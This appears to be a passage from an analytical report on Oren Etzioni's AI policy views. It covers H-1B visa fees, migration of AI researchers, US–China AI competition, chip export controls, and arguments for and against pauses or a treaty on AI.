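Twenty states challenged the fee, and in June 2026 the federal judge Leo Sorokin struck it down nationwide. He found that it was a tax Congress had not authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The White House said it would appeal, and its spokeswoman told the news agency IANS that the president has clear authority to "restrict entry of any class of aliens" (*White House Appeals H-1B $100K Fee Ruling*, 2026). In late July an appeals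 court in Boston refused to reinstate the fee during the appeal because the government had not shown that it was likely to win (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

Fewer researchers were coming by then. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. The report's detailed figures show net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. America's net gain peaked at about 325 people a month in 2022 (roughly 3,900 a year) and was down to 26 a month in 2025 (roughly 310 a year). Even the peak was well under half of the 10,000 Etzioni had in mind.

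These figures exclude talent in China, so we can learn little from them about the largest group of foreign researchers. American policy also cannot explain the whole decline. By 2025, Canada and Germany were both losing more AI researchers than they gained, although Canada had seemed to be benefiting from American restrictions in 2017. Worldwide, moves between countries by people with doctorates in all fields fell by 19% in a year, according to the consultancy BCG (2026). An 80% fall in one year is much steeper, so conditions in the United States probably played a part. The $100,000 fee can explain little of that fall because it took effect only in late September 2025.

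## How does he describe the rivalry with China, and what do critics of the "AI race" say?

Etzioni calls US–Chinese competition over AI regrettable but "probably also inevitable", because he thinks China breaks the rules of the world economy. Since 2017 he has argued that America would fall behind if it slowed its AI research. Critics of the "AI race", who are addressing a common view of AI rather than Etzioni himself, argue that the two countries want different things, that there is no finish line, and that racing makes AI less safe. The safety objection is the hardest for him to answer, because he argues against one country slowing down alone and has said much less about countries agreeing to slow down together.

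### The "AI collision" article

Etzioni's *U.S., China headed for AI collision* (December 2025) opens with a friendly phone call between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Etzioni thinks the warmth hides a rivalry over the century's most important technology.

Etzioni begins with a smuggling case. On 20 November 2025 the Justice Department charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export about 400 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most AI, to China without a licence. They had received $3.89 million from China. The case suggests that Chinese buyers want American chips enough to pay smugglers. It doesn't show that the Chinese government was involved, and 400 chips is a small number compared with the tens of thousands that the largest AI models need.

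Etzioni connects the smuggling to Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, a goal he and Cady had responded to in 2019. He credits China's progress to government money, citing a study by professors at Harvard, MIT and Oxford. It found that venture capital funds connected to the government put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. The total doesn't measure what the money achieved, since private investors might have backed some of those companies anyway.

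His main example of misconduct is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2020 the Justice Department indicted Huawei and four subsidiaries, mostly over attempts to steal American trade secrets. Etzioni writes that Huawei paid bonuses to employees who obtained rivals' confidential information and told staff not to cooperate with investigators. He states this as fact, although an indictment is only an accusation.

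He is also struck by Huawei's announcement of Flex:ai, software that gets more work out of existing AI chips. The announcement ended with a claim, attributed to unnamed "sources", that the tool would help China create a chip 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's. Etzioni calls this the most important detail, though he finds the attribution curious. An anonymous claim about a future chip is weak evidence of what Huawei can build.

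The only American policy Etzioni praises is the administration's decision in June 2025 to let Hewlett Packard Enterprise merge with Juniper Networks, both of which compete with Huawei. He writes that the administration "wisely approved" the deal, though the version in The Blaze omits "wisely." A national security official told Axios that blocking the deal would have helped Chinese competitors. Etzioni doesn't discuss the usual objection to such mergers, that American customers end up with fewer suppliers and may pay more.

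He concludes that the two countries are "on a collision course over AI" and adds that, according to the Justice Department, China uses AI to strengthen its military, test weapons of mass destruction and increase surveillance. All this gives Washington reasons to distrust Beijing, but it is weaker support for the word "inevitable", because governments that distrust each other can still make agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

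The article never mentions immigration, which was central to his advice in 2019. He was still discussing the subject in an interview published in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI – Separating Hype from Reality* (2023), where he described having three minutes to present his ideas to the president at a White House round table. He used part of that time to ask for easier immigration for highly skilled AI workers and students, which he said would take political will but no money.

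One short article can't show that he has changed his mind since then, but its argument makes it harder to persuade US officials to follow his earlier advice. That advice depended largely on Chinese researchers, and officials are less likely to welcome them if they see Chinese companies as agents of a government that steals secrets.

### China as a reason not to slow down

Etzioni used China as an argument against slowing AI before he published any citation figures. In 2017 Elon Musk urged America's governors to regulate AI "before it's too late". Etzioni answered in the New York Times that if the United States slowed down out of caution, "nations like China will overtake us". He proposed instead to make people legally responsible for what their AI systems do, require the systems to disclose that they are not human, and protect confidential information. The Community Voice's *How to Regulate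 Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints the article.

He went on to distinguish research from applications. In *Point*, his 2018 contribution to a debate on regulation in Communications of the ACM, he argued that existing agencies should regulate AI in cars, medicine and other uses but leave research alone. He wrote that research would continue around the world whatever the US government did, and that America had to keep up "or suffer economically and security-wise".

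Etzioni seems to have become more accepting of AI weapons. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2017, he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, thought it sensible to pause the development of "killing machines" until countries agreed on limits. They also wanted to explore a ban on fully autonomous weapons that would include Russia, China and North Korea. In 2018, "Don't weaponize AI" was the first of his rules. In 2023 he told the Technology Policy Institute that an AI arms race was under way. He worried about the Pentagon's AI weapons, but worried more that America's adversaries would build better ones while America built none.

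He used the same reasoning that year against an open letter, organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Etzioni said a pause would only "give a lead to our international competitors who won't abide by it", or help Musk, who had signed, to catch up.

This argument assumes that competitors would continue during a pause and that six months matters. Etzioni gave no evidence for the first assumption, although it was plausible because the pause was voluntary and nobody in China was obliged to join it. The second fits poorly with his advice to the same audience not to extrapolate from AI's rapid recent progress, since a six-month pause would have set America back less if progress was about to slow.

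Etzioni still supports some controls on AI. When he debated Tegmark in 2026, the two agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, according to Etzioni's account that October.

### Summits and blacklists in 2026

The year after the "collision" article brought both diplomacy and retaliation. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, White House officials told reporters that the leaders might discuss a channel of communication on AI, though they hadn't decided how formal it should be. Technology policy experts told The Hill that they expected little because the two governments trusted each other so little. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he wrote that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different.

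Etzioni opens his July 2026 Washington Examiner article with the blacklists the US and China imposed on each other's companies in June, which he describes as part of a "growing technological rivalry". The Pentagon listed dozens of Chinese companies for alleged ties to China's military. In late June China responded by adding ten American companies to its export control list and barring government purchases from nearly 50.

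Contact between the governments continued after that. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two still had plenty to discuss. McFaul (2026) wrote in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that Trump was travelling to China again on 18 November.

Etzioni had expected the leaders to concentrate on the friendlier parts of the relationship when they met, so the summits don't contradict him. The blacklists are the kind of conflict he predicted, but he never said what would count as a collision. He was right within months if he meant worsening trade restrictions, but a break in relations had not happened by November 2026. Both countries have strong reasons to avoid one. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, estimates that fully separating the two economies would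 cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

### Models and chips in late 2026

The best Chinese AI models are still some months behind the best American ones, though the gap narrows and widens as new models appear. In the summer of 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus judged Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 largely on a par with the best American models. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

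The United States also leads in AI chips, but Washington has been inconsistent about using that lead against China. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips in 2022. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the limits, but the Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. In December 2025, the month of Etzioni's article, Trump announced he would allow sales of some advanced AI chips to China. That decision is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's statement that the administration "recognizes the threat".

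China's models have spread widely because most are open, so anyone can download them, run them cheaply and adapt them. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* reports that they generally trail the best American models but are gaining users around the world, including in the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Developers often use OpenRouter to compare models and prices, so the ranking probably exaggerates the popularity of cheap models. Still, American firms that build products on Chinese models benefit when those models improve, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of a race between two countries.

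### Do the two countries want the same thing?

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) that the two countries are pursuing different ends. He rejects the way American technology leaders often describe the competition, as a race to build a "super" intelligence that will let the winner dominate the world.

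Figures on factory robots give this view some support. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined and almost nine times as many as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The AI in these robots needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot. A government that mainly wants more productive factories has less reason to care who builds superintelligence first.

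But countries can be rivals without having the same goal. Chinese and American companies compete for chips and foreign customers, and China's developers are building general-purpose models as well as factory software. The military uses Etzioni mentions would also worry Washington whatever Beijing thought about superintelligence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that whether this is a race depends on whether the two countries are in an existential struggle. People who disagree about that are unlikely to resolve it by comparing the countries' AI strategies.

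### Can anyone win?

*The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that a race has a clearly defined finish line. The space race had one, because everyone could tell when someone had landed on the Moon, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared: that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The Asia Society analysis disputes the third. It says AI models are becoming interchangeable, and that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

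Defenders of the race idea can answer that a lead might grow by itself once AI does much of AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If both countries advance at the same speed, the lead will still be six months a year later, but if AI doubles the leader's rate of progress while the rival's stays the same, it will be 18 months. The rival can limit this by copying published methods or building on open models, so even a growing lead need not be permanent.

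Etzioni can't easily use that reply, since he doubts that AI will become superintelligent and take over. But he doesn't need it, because a country that falls behind can lose sales and military strength even if nobody wins the race. The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar case in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025). He thinks China could now surpass the United States, and wants democracies to remove obstacles to AI progress so that they can build models that support human rights and the rule of law.

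### Does racing make AI less safe?

A developer that fears losing its lead has more reason to release its models early, which leaves less time to test them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that competition prevents the heads of AI companies from slowing down on their own, according to Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026).

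In his remarks about the six-month pause, Etzioni argued that if America slows down and China doesn't, the world gets the same risks with China in the lead. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the assumption that China would keep going. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

The case for an agreement does not depend on settling that disagreement. Both governments might prefer slowing down together to racing, yet still race because each fears being the only one to slow down. A treaty would address that fear and avoid Etzioni's objection to a one-sided pause. He accepted this logic for autonomous weapons in 2017, when he and his father wanted to explore a ban that included China.

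Some people who take the rivalry seriously have moved in this direction. In July 2026, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quoted a China hawk, a co-host of the podcast Last Week in AI, as saying that a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". The Trump administration had recently kept two powerful models off the market while it assessed their risks. If Washington is going to delay American models anyway, it has more to gain from persuading Beijing to do the same. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, argues that the United States should stay ahead of China in the technology while working with it on the risks.

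The best remaining argument against a treaty is that either side might cheat. Etzioni made this point about weapons in 2023, when he told the Technology Policy Institute that AI is much harder to track than uranium enrichment because it is "in a computer somewhere". This is a serious problem for small systems, which can run almost anywhere. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, but inspectors would still need a way to check what the chips inside were doing.
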